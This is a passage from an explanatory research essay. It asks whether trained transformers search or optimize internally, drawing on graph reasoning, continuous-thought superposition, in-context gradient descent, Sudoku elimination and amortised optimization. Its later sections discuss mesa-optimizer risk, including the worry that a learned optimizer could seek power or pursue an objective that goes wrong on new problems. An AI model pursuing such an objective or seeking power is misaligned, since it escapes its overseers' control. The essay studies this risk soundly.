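A network can also be accurate without expanding anything. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs to say which pairs of nodes were connected. The transformers were almost perfect on new random graphs but failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains, even though each chain is nine steps long, which is within the theoretical limit for two layers. Ye and colleagues trace this kind of failure to training graphs that exceed the limit, which reward the shortcut of guessing that two nodes are connected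 if both have many neighbours. When they trained only on graphs within the limit, the transformers learned to expand step by step. Accuracy on ordinary random graphs would hardly show which of the two methods a transformer was using.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested much larger models on star-shaped graphs, which have several equally long branches leading out from a centre. The model had to name the first node on the branch that ends at the target, without writing anything beforehand. In training it was given only the right answer, and only problems of one length. A tiny eight-layer transformer learned to solve problems of up to three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to solve problems of up to five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could test only by putting examples in the prompt, solved problems of up to seven.

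These figures are the greatest lengths at which a model did detectably better than guessing, so they don't imply reliable performance. They also don't show how many steps the layers can carry out. Models that trained on six-step problems never beat guessing, but some that trained on shorter problems did better than chance on problems of up to eight steps. The models seem to struggle largely because they have to discover the method from final answers alone.

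The method may not involve any comparison. The tiny transformer attended mostly to the path from the target back to the centre, at least when there were three or more branches. In a star, every node outside the centre has exactly one node before it, so a network that works backward has only one node to move to at each step. It takes several steps, each depending on the last, without producing a wrong candidate, as when someone solves an equation by rearranging it. A process can therefore proceed in steps without being search under the generate-and-evaluate definition.

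### Many nodes in one vector

A network can also get more steps by running again on its own output. A language model normally writes a word and reads it back, which commits it to that word. The Coconut method, short for "chain of continuous thought", instead feeds back the vector (the list of numbers) that the model would have used to choose the word. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can use these vectors to explore many branches of a graph at once.

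In their construction, every node *v* has its own vector *u*ᵥ of length 1, at right angles to all the others. If *V*꜀ is the set of nodes within *c* steps of the start, the vector after *c* steps is

*t*꜀ = (1/√|*V*꜀|) × the sum of *u*ᵥ over all *v* in *V*꜀.

In the example graph, *t*₁ is (*u*_S + *u*_A + *u*_B)/√3. The first layer attaches the two ends of each edge to a marker for that edge. In the second layer, the current vector attends to every edge that starts at a node it already contains, and adds the node at the other end. The edges from A and B add C and D, so *t*₂ contains five nodes. The network then removes any noise and gives all the nodes equal weight.

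The task is to decide which of two destinations can be reached from the start. Suppose they are G and an unconnected node H. After four steps, the vector contains all seven nodes in the example, so its inner product with *u*_G (multiply the matching entries and add the results) is 1/√7, or about 0.38. Its inner product with *u*_H is 0, so the network answers G. After three steps, both inner products would have been 0. The construction needs as many feedback steps as the longest shortest path in the graph, because each step extends the frontier by only one edge.

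Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on problems of three or four steps. It was almost perfect, while the same model trained to write out its reasoning got about 75% and a 12-layer version of that model got 83%, where guessing would get 50%. The inner products also fitted the construction. They were clearly higher for nodes reachable from the start within the number of steps taken so far than for other nodes, and higher still for nodes on the frontier, exactly that many steps away.

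### Do trained models use the frontier?

The inner products, like accurate probes, don't prove that a model uses the frontier. Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models adapted to this method often don't use the frontier.

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) trained GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with the Coconut method, then tested them with and without continuous thoughts. GPT-2 scored 99.0% both ways, and no model lost more than 1 percentage point when the thoughts were removed. In GPT-2, the final answer was already the most prominent node at the first step. Apparently the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and then kept it through the later steps.

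By contrast, a two-layer model trained from scratch fell from 94.5% to 13.8% accuracy without its continuous thoughts. Its intermediate vectors favoured the correct next node but also gave some weight to wrong neighbours. This supports Zhu and colleagues, whose model was also trained from scratch. But 13.8% is far worse than guessing between two destinations, so removing the thoughts probably disrupted more than the search.

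In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) trained a control version of GPT-2 that had extra positions for thoughts but never fed its output back. It showed the same apparent expansion and narrowing of a frontier as Coconut. Removing the thoughts lowered Coconut's accuracy on the graph task only slightly, from 98.0% to 97.8%. In arithmetic, removing them cut its accuracy from 35.7% to 7.7%, so the thoughts mattered there, but they showed little sign of containing several alternatives.

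*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It reports that, on arithmetic problems, the continuous thoughts of a differently trained model spread their support over about three or four lines of reasoning. This measures what the thoughts resemble, and Aswal and colleagues found that kind of evidence unreliable without controls and interventions. For now, the best evidence that a model both represents and needs a frontier comes from small models trained from scratch on graph problems.

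### Expanding without ranking

In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the frontier doesn't meet the evaluation condition while it is growing, because every node gets the same weight. The destinations play no part until the end, when the network compares how strongly each is present. The construction therefore combines blind expansion with a single round of parallel scoring, which meets the lower threshold but not the higher one.

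Breadth-first search, which expands options blindly, is still search in the ordinary sense, like the race between routes in the Sokoban network, but its only evaluation is a test for the goal. Ma and Sojoudi show that such a test can fail to pick out the shorter route. If a node leads both directly to the target and to a neighbour one step from it, a network that looks two steps ahead finds that both moves qualify. It may take the detour because it never compares the distances. A definition that requires scores to guide the search should exclude breadth-first search, unless it counts "reachable or not" as a score.

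The trained model does rank its frontier to some extent. At the fourth step, its average attention was 0.12 for edges from nodes it hadn't reached, 0.61 for edges from the frontier, and 2.23 for edges on the path to the right answer. Attention affects how strongly each new node enters the next vector, so this could be evaluation guiding generation, as the higher threshold requires. The preference might instead have come from training that showed the model the correct path at every step, so Zhu and colleagues trained another version on randomly chosen frontier nodes at the intermediate steps. It developed a similar preference. A further test could keep the graph fixed and change only the destinations. If the attention moved to the new path before the final step, the ranking would depend on the goal.

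Some of the ranking may have nothing to do with the goal. *Emergence of Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on how training produces these vectors, analyses a number *μ* that measures how strongly the model attends to edges leading out of nodes it has already reached. If two such edges lead to one node and only one leads to another, the first node gets 2*μ* and the second gets *μ*. After a softmax, the first would have 2.7 times the weight of the second when *μ* is 1, but 148 times when *μ* is 5. The model would then give the second node almost no weight because fewer edges lead to it, even if it was on the only path to the destination.

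They proved that *μ* rises during training and then stays bounded, assuming a simplified second layer and a first layer that already copies edges correctly. The model learns to follow edges without favoring the nodes with the most incoming edges too heavily. On this account, the model keeps several branches because a poor score has only limited influence on what it expands next.

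## Does gradient descent inside a network count as generating and evaluating?

Gradient descent looks for a good solution by repeatedly improving a single one. A trained network can carry it out in a forward pass, using examples in its input. This is an awkward case for the generate-and-evaluate definition because few people would deny that gradient descent optimizes something, yet it is hard to say what candidates it generates and evaluates.

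### Fitting a line in three steps

Suppose the input contains two examples, (1, 2) and (2, 4), each of which pairs a number *x* with a target *y*. The task is to predict the target for *x* = 3 with the model *y* = *wx*. The loss measures how badly a value of *w* fits the examples:

*L*(*w*) = ½[(*w* − 2)² + (2*w* − 4)²].

The slope of this loss is 5*w* − 10. Gradient descent multiplies the slope by a step size, here 0.1, and subtracts the result from *w*. If *w* starts at 0, the slope is −10, so *w* rises by 1. At *w* = 1 the slope is −5, so *w* rises by 0.5.

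| Steps taken | *w* | Slope | Loss | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | −2.5 | 0.625 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | −1.25 | 0.156 | 5.25 |

Each step halves the remaining distance to the best value, *w* = 2, which predicts 6.

### The same steps as attention

*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attention layer can take these steps. The layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score. In the example, the keys are the inputs 1 and 2, the values are the targets 2 and 4, and the query is the new input 3. The scores are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the layer computes 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30. Multiplying by the step size of 0.1 gives 3, the same prediction as one step of gradient descent. The results agree because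 the first step sets *w* to 0.1 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4), and predicting for 3 multiplies the same products by 3.

The layer never computes *w*. It subtracts the current solution's prediction from each target, which leaves errors of 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights uses these errors as its values and gets 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5, so the prediction rises to 4.5. The errors are then 0.5 and 1, and a third layer adds 0.75. So *K* layers can take *K* steps, though the current solution exists only in the predictions and errors it produces. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) changes the task so that the transformer has to output *w* itself.

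Von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems, most with ten examples and ten numbers per input. Apart from a difference in scale, the trained weights matched those they had worked out by hand. A layer with weights halfway between the two sets performed just as well. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer to speed up progress. This is unusually good evidence about an algorithm inside a trained network, because it comes from the weights as well as the outputs.

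### One solution and no comparison

This network doesn't fit the three steps of the generate-and-evaluate definition well, because it has only one solution at a time and always replaces it with the next. "Habit" was a plausible candidate in the rhyming couplet because it could be present and still be rejected in favor of "rabbit", but this network never selects between *w* = 1 and *w* = 1.5.

The layers don't compute the loss either. The table lists it for the reader, but the layers use only the errors and inputs that determine the slope. Adding 100 to the loss function would change every figure in the loss column without changing any of the steps. It is therefore doubtful that the objective is explicit, since no number in the activations measures how good a solution is.

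The lack of an evaluator matters when a step increases the loss. If the examples are (3, 6) and (6, 12), the best *w* is still 2, but with the same step size, the first step sets *w* to 0.1 × (3 × 6 + 6 × 12) = 9, and the loss rises from 90 to 1,102.5. A system that compared the two solutions would go back to 0. Gradient descent continues to −22.5, which is even worse. Von Oswald and colleagues found that their trained layer had the same weakness. On inputs larger than those in training, its error grew along with gradient descent's.

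### Should the definition stretch?

There is a good argument for counting the successive values of *w* as candidates. Suppose a program is at *w* = 1 and has no formula for the slope of the loss. It could try 0.9 and 1.1, find that their losses are 3.025 and 2.025, and move towards 1.1, which has the lower loss. It would then have generated two candidates, scored them and used the scores to choose a direction. Dividing the difference in loss, −1, by the distance between the candidates, 0.2, gives −5, the exact slope. Gradient descent gets this number from a formula without trying either candidate. If the program is searching, it seems odd to say that it would stop searching if it got the same number with less computation.

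The 2019 paper also supports the broader reading. Hubinger and colleagues call learning algorithms optimizers because they search through possible parameters and improve them with respect to an objective. Most of these algorithms are forms of gradient descent, which updates a single set of weights throughout training. The paper mentions Universal Planning Networks, which have gradient descent built in, as an example of a learned system that performs optimization. So the three-step definition that researchers applied to the Sokoban network is narrower than its source. Finding no competing candidates in a network therefore doesn't rule out that it is an optimizer in the 2019 sense.

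Stretching the definition could make it too broad, because many processes pass through a series of improving states. A room with a thermostat set to 20°C might go from 17°C to 18°C to 19°C before reaching it. Demski's distinction between selection and control would exclude the room, because its earlier temperatures matter as well as its final one. But a transformer's answer also often improves from layer to layer. If every such improvement counted as a new candidate, nearly all transformers would search, and the triviality objection would apply again.

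A narrower extension would require all the updates to follow from one objective. Researchers could test this by raising the second target from 4 to 6 after the first step. The error on that example would become 4, and the next layer should raise the prediction from 3 to 5.7. Later layers should approach 8.4, the prediction of the new best fit. A network that had only learned to move its answer towards the original best-fit prediction of 6 would fail the test.

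This version would include a pocket calculator that finds the square root of 2 by correcting a guess from 1 to 1.5 to 1.417. That seems acceptable for a definition of optimization, but less so for a definition of search, because the calculator never compares alternative guesses. It may be better to distinguish the two terms and call the network in the example an optimizer that doesn't generate and evaluate.

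### Energies and fixed points

Some networks have an optimization problem written into a layer. von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, designed a "mesa-layer" whose output uses the solution with the smallest squared error, plus a penalty on large weights. In the example, the layer would find

*w* = 10 / (5 + *p*),

where *p* is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty *w* is 2, and with *p* = 5 it is 1. The designers stated the objective as plainly as anyone could, but the layer finds the minimum with a formula and produces no other solution on the way. An objective in a network's design is thus no guarantee of an evaluator among its activations.

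Other networks, such as deep equilibrium models, repeat a layer until its output stops changing. The gradient descent rule in the example simplifies to

new *w* = 0.5 × old *w* + 1,

and it settles at 2 because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. Someone who saw only this rule would have no reason to think of a squared error. One could say that the network minimizes its distance from 2, but a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl fits a similar description.

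Energy-based networks can be clearer cases. The image generator of Grathwohl and colleagues would meet the narrower extension because its updates derive from one energy function. It doesn't compare finished images, so to meet the three-step definition it would have to produce several and keep the one with the lowest energy.

### What trained transformers do

The 2022 experiments used simpler layers than those of a language model, trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. In their 2023 paper, von Oswald and colleagues instead used ordinary next-item prediction on artificial sequences, such as ones in which each item is a fixed linear function of the last. Early layers learned to join neighbouring items into pairs, which later layers used as examples. Probes predicted the next item better from deeper layers, and a seven-layer transformer performed much like seven steps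 of a gradient-based algorithm. The probe result is weak evidence on its own, since any network that approached its answer gradually would produce a similar result.

Similar performance doesn't identify the algorithm either, because several methods give the same answer. In the example, dividing the sum of *x* × *y* (10) by the sum of *x*² (5) gives *w* = 2 directly. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (2026) reports that a small trained transformer uses a direct formula of this kind. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that trained transformers use the loss's curvature as well as its slope. In the example, dividing the slope of −10 by the curvature of 5 and reversing the sign gives a single step of 2.

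Even gradient descent would need only one step if the step size were 0.2. A network always trained on the inputs 1 and 2 could learn that step size and never produce an intermediate solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes more generally that the problems a network is trained on shape the algorithm it learns, for instance by teaching it how to rescale typical inputs.

A better test is to change the problems. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained 12-layer transformers to fit lines and curves with coefficients between −1 and 1. On straight lines, the average squared error was 0.000009. Doubling the range of the coefficients raised it to 0.04, more than 4,000 times as much. Gradient descent wouldn't degrade this much. If the targets in the worked example double to 4 and 8, the successive values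 of *w* double to 2, 3 and 3.5, so the squared error is only four times as large. The error of one standard method that Naim and colleagues tested for comparison did rise about fourfold.

The transformers failed partly because a final normalization step limits how large their output can be, but versions trained without that step also failed. So these transformers were probably not running plain gradient descent, even though they could solve the training problems almost perfectly. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) distinguishes what an architecture can express from what it learns from data. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that the architecture can express gradient descent, and that a few simplified networks learn it from data.

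For language models, the evidence is weaker. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) studied how LLaMa-7B learns from examples in its prompt (in-context learning). The order of those examples affects a language model's answers, but it would make no difference to gradient descent on a batch, which adds up the examples' contributions. Shen and colleagues also point out that the hand-built construction would need some weight matrices with over 99.99% of their entries equal to zero, far from what they found in real models. They concluded that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent remained an open hypothesis.

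More recent work gives other explanations at least as much support. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) had frontier models edit a small language model's weights so that it could do a task, such as naming antonyms or doubling numbers, without examples in the prompt. The frontier models most often measured the shift that examples cause in the activations at the end of the prompt, then wrote that shift into the weights. With the finished edits, the small model averaged between 88% and 93% accuracy, about the same as with 16 examples in the prompt. This suggests that the examples mainly indicate which familiar task to do. But a simple script that wrote in one such shift scored under 2% on the arithmetic tasks, so this explanation is incomplete.

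Skianis and Likas also trained the small model on the same examples by gradient descent. The trained model's answers matched the prompted model's 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 83% to 85% for the edited models. Agreement in answers therefore can't show whether the prompted model was doing something like gradient descent. *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators* (Xiong, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) still describes the mechanism as not fully understood.

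### An update that nobody computes

Some papers make the much more general claim that any context acts like a change to the model's weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by 4, and the context changes that input from 2 to 3, so the output is 12. Without the context, the input would be 2, and the layer would need a weight of 6 to give the same output. The context is therefore equivalent to adding 2 to the weight. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to language models such as Gemma 3 1B and describes the equivalent updates as steps of gradient descent.

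However, the network never makes these updates. Dherin and colleagues say so clearly, and note that the equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network. They add that any sequence of additions can be written as gradient descent. For example, if a number *w* goes from 1 to 4 to 2, it has taken a gradient step on the loss −30*w* and then one on the loss 20*w*, with a step size of 0.1. Each step has its own loss, chosen to produce the step that happened, as the brick's objective was.

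Dherin and colleagues reply that the slopes are interesting because they measure how much each new piece of context changes the layer's output. With linear attention and suitable weights, their updates reduce to a real gradient step on a squared error. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open whether all the steps in a language model improve the same objective.

A language model can respond to scores supplied in its prompt. Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, studied prompts that contain earlier answers, each with a score. The models' attention weights correlated strongly with the scores, and their outputs shifted towards the high-scoring answers. This is closer to generating and evaluating than the regression example, since several scored options are present at once. But the prompt contains both the options and the scores,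 so the forward pass only has to favour the options with higher scores.

### An optimizer with a harmless objective

The 2022 paper's claim that its trained transformers became mesa-optimizers started a dispute in the online discussion where nostalgebraist objected that the transformers could not switch to a different loss. One commenter granted that the transformers were technically running an optimization, but thought this missed what makes mesa-optimizers worrying. Seeking power, for example, is only useful for some objectives. The commenter argued that most concerns about optimizers don't apply when the function being optimized doesn't grade outputs by their consequences in the world, and gave the example of a model that minimizes (*x*² − 2)², which amounts to finding a square root of 2.

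Another participant replied by quoting the 2019 definition, which doesn't mention consequences. If an optimizer had to seek power and care about consequences, even the gradient descent that trains networks wouldn't count as one. The first commenter answered that these systems could be called optimizers, but that most functions are perfectly safe to optimize. By the end, their disagreement was mostly about whether the word "mesa-optimizer" should signal danger.

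The reply is right about the definition, but a good fit to two examples gives a network no reason to influence anything outside its calculation, so the objection is right about the risk. A third participant suggested a more limited use for the finding. Some people had argued that training was unlikely to produce any internal optimization algorithm because one would be inefficient or hard to learn. The small transformers are a counterexample to that argument, but they don't answer the separate argument that training is unlikely to produce an optimizer that has goals about the world.

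Even a harmless objective, such as fitting a line, can suit the training data but be slightly wrong on a new kind of problem, which is the pattern that worried Hubinger and colleagues. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues gave regression problems to transformers they had trained on sequences. The transformers had learned to treat every two neighbouring items as an example, which was correct for the sequences. In a regression prompt that lists 1, 2, 2, 4, the real examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), but the transformer also pairs the first target with the second input and gets (2, 2). The best fit to all three pairs is *w* = 14/9, or about 1.56, which predicts 4.7 instead of 6 for an input of 3. The researchers attribute the transformers' poor regression results to these false pairs.

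## Can a system search without listing candidates?

A network that fits a line by gradient descent has a complete solution at every step, even if it never compares two solutions. Many puzzle solvers have no complete solution until they finish. The generate-and-evaluate definition may therefore exclude some very effective ways of solving problems, which is the opposite problem from counting every classifier as search.

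### A timetable solved by crossing out

A school has to fit art, biology, chemistry and drama into four one-hour slots starting at 9, 10, 11 and 12. The art teacher arrives at 11. Biology and chemistry both need the laboratory, which closes at 11, and the chemistry teacher leaves at 10. The drama teacher leaves at 12. Chemistry can only be at 9, which rules out that slot for the other subjects. Biology must then be at 10, which leaves 11 for drama and 12 for art.

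| Lesson | Possible slots at first | After placing chemistry | After placing biology | After placing drama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 11, 12 | 11, 12 | 11, 12 | 12 |
| Biology | 9, 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Chemistry | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Drama | 9, 10, 11 | 10, 11 | 11 | 11 |

There are 24 ways to put four lessons in four slots. A generate-and-test program would write out whole timetables and might reject 23 of them. Someone who works by elimination forms only the right one. Placing chemistry at 9 rules out 18 timetables at once, without listing any of them. In all, the solver crosses out 12 of the 16 pairings of a lesson with a slot. With ten lessons and ten slots, there would be over 3.6 million timetables but only 100 pairings.

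One could argue that the pairings are the candidates, since the definition that Taufeeque and colleagues used for Sokoban allows partial plans, and the solver represents and rejects "drama at 10". But the solver rejects it because biology has to be at 10, not because it scores worse than "drama at 11", which is just the option that remains. We could call this a score of 0 against a score of 1, as with the padlock codes, but the scores would only restate which option was crossed out.

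Elimination can leave more than one solution. If the chemistry teacher stayed until 11, only art could fill the last slot, so only drama could fill the one before it, but the two sciences could go in either order. The school would then need a preference to choose between the two remaining timetables, so it would be scoring candidates again.

The Sudoku solver in *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) mixes the two methods in the same way. In Sudoku, the player fills a 9 by 9 grid so that every row, column and 3 by 3 box contains each digit once. Norvig's program has two rules. If a cell has only one possible digit, the program removes that digit from the other cells in its row, column and box. If a digit has only one possible place in a row, column or box, the program puts it there. These rules solved an easy puzzle, but on a hard one they left 61 cells uncertain, with about 4.6 × 10³⁸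 ways to fill them, so the program had to guess. One cell could hold 6 or 9, and trying 9 quickly led to a contradiction, which eliminated half of the combinations. The program looked at 25 possibilities and guessed in only 9 cells.

Norvig calls the guessing "search" and the use of the rules "constraint propagation". The encyclopedia entry *Constraint Satisfaction* similarly distinguishes search, which moves through partial solutions, from consistency inference, which reasons through equivalent versions of the problem. So specialists in these puzzles already use "search" in a sense that doesn't apply to how the timetable was solved.

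### Chunks and threats

NicholasKees and janus think a definition based on listing and scoring solutions misses most of what people do when they search. They think people often work in a compressed version of the solution space, or in a different space.

Their example of compression is a chess master who remembers a familiar group of pawns as one unit instead of remembering where each pawn stands. Masters lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, so their units must leave out most possible arrangements. Similarly, a school that always taught biology straight after chemistry could treat them as one double lesson. It would then have three things to arrange and 6 timetables to consider instead of 24.

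Compression makes candidates harder to find but doesn't remove them. A school that wrote out all 6 timetables of double lessons and scored them would still be generating and evaluating. A network could do the same with units that no researcher has thought of. NicholasKees and janus warn that more compressed representations are harder to tell from noise. A probe for ordinary chess moves might find nothing even if the network was comparing plans.

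Their other case is a bigger problem for the definition. A chess player may look for threats before looking for moves, because any successful plan has to deal with them. The things the player considers "may not map to solutions at all". A threat isn't a move the player could select or reject, so it isn't a candidate in the sense used here. The player might still compare threats to find the most urgent one, which would be generating and evaluating threats instead of moves. But the timetable example shows that a solver can also work on constraints without comparing anything.

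NicholasKees and janus suggest that a transformer might alternate between the two spaces, using an early guess at the answer to find constraints and then using those constraints to improve the guess. This was speculation in 2022, but researchers have since found a network that works largely by elimination.

### A network that plays Sudoku by elimination

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on records of a program solving 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles. The network writes one placement at a time, such as a 5 in the top left cell, and solved 97.5% of new puzzles.

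Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80% accuracy. In the middle layers, probes for whether a digit was already in a row, column or box were perfectly accurate, as were probes for which digits were still possible in a cell. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* (2024) had already reported that a Sudoku transformer's activations contain such sets of possible digits.

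Kniazev and Fijalkow also found how the network uses this information. Some attention heads specialise in a group of rows or columns or in a single box, and lower the logits of digits already placed there. Replacing one of these heads' outputs with its average raised the logits of illegal placements in that head's area by between 0.9 and 1.7. The last layer contains 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Such a neuron adds about 3 to the logits of all nine digits for its cell, so it helps choose which cell to fill but not which digit to put there. By that point, the right digit is already ahead of the other eight in nearly 99% of cases.

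The network ends each forward pass with 729 logits, one for every digit in every cell, and returns the highest, so it meets the literal generate-and-evaluate definition, as any classifier does. But it computes those scores by ruling out digits. The researchers' account doesn't involve any completed grids, let alone competing ones, so someone who looked for rival solutions in the activations would probably conclude that the network wasn't doing anything like search. On puzzles that need guesses, the network writes the guesses and retractions into its output, because the records it was trained on contain them.

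### Two meanings of "search"

In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, people disagreed about whether such methods are search. The post, by Ivan Vendrov, replied to the 2019 paper's argument that training should favour internal search because a search procedure is a compact substitute for a complicated policy. Vendrov answered that compactness matters mainly to human programmers, who save their own time by writing a short program and letting the computer do the work. Gradient descent instead adjusts a network whose memory and number of computation steps are fixed. Any steps and memory the network uses to evaluate candidates can't be used for a better direct policy.

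Vendrov's argument is about enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences. John Wentworth considered this only one kind of search, brute force, and replied that the arguments Vendrov was attacking concerned general problem solving. Both agreed that people evaluate few candidates, and Vendrov concluded from this that people don't search very much.

The choice of word affects how widely Vendrov's argument applies. Evaluating millions of candidates takes a lot of computation, but crossing out pairings in a timetable takes little, so a limit on computation gives much less reason to expect training to avoid the second method. Vendrov also remarked that an infinitely efficient search would never consider a suboptimal action. Under a definition that counts candidates, a solver therefore searches less as it gets better at finding answers.

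Wentworth set out the broader notion in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), using a trip to the grocery store as an example. The planner has a full calendar and a dozen stores to choose from, so time is a tight constraint and location a loose one. The planner therefore finds a free slot first, then picks a store near wherever they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, which favors a slot at the end of the day. The planner can work through these constraints without comparing two complete trips.

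Ignoring most of the constraints at first is a general technique called relaxation. It can also produce the estimates that guide other searches. For example, if you ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path to the exit is a straight line, and A* can use its length as an estimate. So a system could generate its own heuristics for a new problem, whereas Shannon and the other early programmers supplied them by hand.

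Wentworth's post also argues that A* doesn't list and reject whole plans. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it finds routes to intermediate places such as San Francisco and Sacramento rather than many complete routes to Seattle. This is a good argument against requiring complete solutions, but not against requiring candidates, because the partial routes are candidates and A* chooses among them by score.

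A commenter asked whether the listing had just moved somewhere else. A program that shows only open stores, for example, still has to check each store's hours in a database. Wentworth replied that listing options is fine once the problem is small, and that most of the work is in breaking a big problem into small ones. This seems right about efficiency, but it also means that finding a small comparison inside a network wouldn't show that the comparison did most of the problem-solving.

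### Learning the answers

Some networks may give the same answers as a search without listing candidates or working through constraints. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* explains how. A direct optimizer works out a response to the situation in front of it. If *s*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* in situation *x*, it computes

*y* = argmax over *y* of *s*(*x*, *y*).

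An amortised optimizer starts from a collection of situations and good answers, and learns a function *f* that maps one to the other. It then computes

*y* = *f*(*x*).

The word "amortized" comes from spreading a cost over many uses. Building the collection and training on it take a lot of computation, but afterwards each answer needs only one forward pass.

The school could solve every possible timetable puzzle once and store the answers in a table. With four slots, at least one of which must be open, each lesson has 15 possible sets of open slots, so four lessons give 15⁴ = 50,625 possible puzzles. Looking up the row for this week's teachers would give chemistry, biology, drama, art, with no crossing out. Ten lessons and ten slots would need a table with more than 10³⁰ rows. A network that handled ten lessons reliably would have to learn something more general, which might be a set of shortcuts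 or elimination itself.

In *PlayPolicy* (2026), a planner generates sequences of actions for a robot, predicts their results with a learned model of the world and picks the best sequence. Because this is slow, the researchers then train a second network to predict the planner's choice from the robot's recent observations and its goal. The training data contain the winning sequences but not the losing ones or their scores, so the second network sees no examples of how to compare sequences, though it could learn to do so anyway.

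*Learning through Internalization* (Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) formally defines this kind of replacement. A network internalizes a slower system built around an earlier version of itself if it gives the same output as that system on every input in less time. One of the paper's examples is Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which scored positions with a formula. The slow system ran a two-move minimax search that used this formula to evaluate positions, and Samuel adjusted the formula to bring its score for the current position closer to the search's result. In the earlier minimax example, where the highest worst case was 3, a formula that had fully internalized the search would return 3 without scoring any of the six later positions.

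The definition covers outputs and running time but not how the fast network gets its answers. Tsilivis and colleagues studied how networks do this, using tasks such as adding numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by 7. For the inputs 3, 5 and 6, the running totals are 3, 1 and 0. They first trained transformers to write every running total, then gradually removed the totals from the training examples until the transformers gave only the last one. Four-layer transformers could learn to do 25 additions this way, and in some tasks a single layer was enough. With the total number of weights held roughly constant, making a network wider helped more than making it deeper. This suggests that the networks didn't carry out the steps they had first written out one after another in successive layers.

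In a simpler case, a direct calculation can replace the steps. Suppose the task is to say whether the number of ones in 1, 0, 1, 1 is odd. A network that writes its steps can keep a running answer of odd, odd, even, odd. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the task from written steps and then answer without any of the intermediate answers. It adds the bits to get 3 and applies a function that returns 1 for odd numbers.

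These tasks have steps but no competing options, so they are only indirect evidence about internalized search. They do show that a network can learn from a procedure's results and end up with a different procedure. When the researchers changed the mix of inputs, networks that wrote out the totals almost always stayed accurate, while those that had internalized them often failed.

A network trained on a search's results may still search internally. Leela's policy network learned from games that an earlier version played using tree search, and the network itself looks ahead. Millidge describes a mesa-optimizer as a direct optimizer that arises inside an amortised one when solving the problem afresh is the best way to get the right answer. Millidge thought the fixed length of a forward pass would make a powerful mesa-optimizer hard to build. A commenter on Millidge's post objected that nobody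 knows what a direct optimizer requires, and that the range of possible networks is very large.

### Does a broader definition let the classifier back in?

The simplest definition that includes the timetable solver is that search shrinks a large space of possibilities to one that meets some criterion. NicholasKees and janus describe what their examples of search have in common in roughly this way. But this definition also includes the toy classifier and the photo tagger with its 100 yes-or-no tags, so the triviality objection fully applies.

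Wentworth's definition excludes the toy classifier, but it covers only a process's inputs and outputs, so it can't distinguish elimination from a large enough lookup table. In *What's General-Purpose Search*, an observer checks a plan's consequences to tell whether the search worked, but the search itself need not include that check. This abandons the aim of Filan and the 2019 paper, which was a definition that someone could check by looking at the algorithm.

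A commenter on that post objected that its definition seemed to include matrix inversion, a standard way to fit a line, and preferred to reserve "search" for processes that weigh proposals. One proposal could be enough. For example, someone might recognise the problem, think of inverting a matrix and judge that this will work, but would have considered another method if the matrix had been too large. This idea is attractive because a researcher could test it by making the matrix larger. But it still requires a candidate, which is now a method rather than an answer, so it doesn't cover the timetable.

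A more promising extension would require the system to represent which options are still open, and to use the fact that one option has closed to close others. Researchers could test for this by intervening to put 10 back among chemistry's possible slots, which should make 9 possible again for biology. The photo tagger fails this test because its tags don't affect each other. The toy classifier fails because changing the dog score doesn't change the cat or bird scores. A network that had memorised the table of timetables would also fail, because it has no list of open slots to change.

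The Sudoku network passes part of the test. When Kniazev and Fijalkow changed its activations to indicate that a digit was already in a cell's row, column and box, it chose a different placement in 99% of cases. They didn't test whether one elimination leads to another within a forward pass, so the network may do only one round of elimination, place a digit and start again from the new board.

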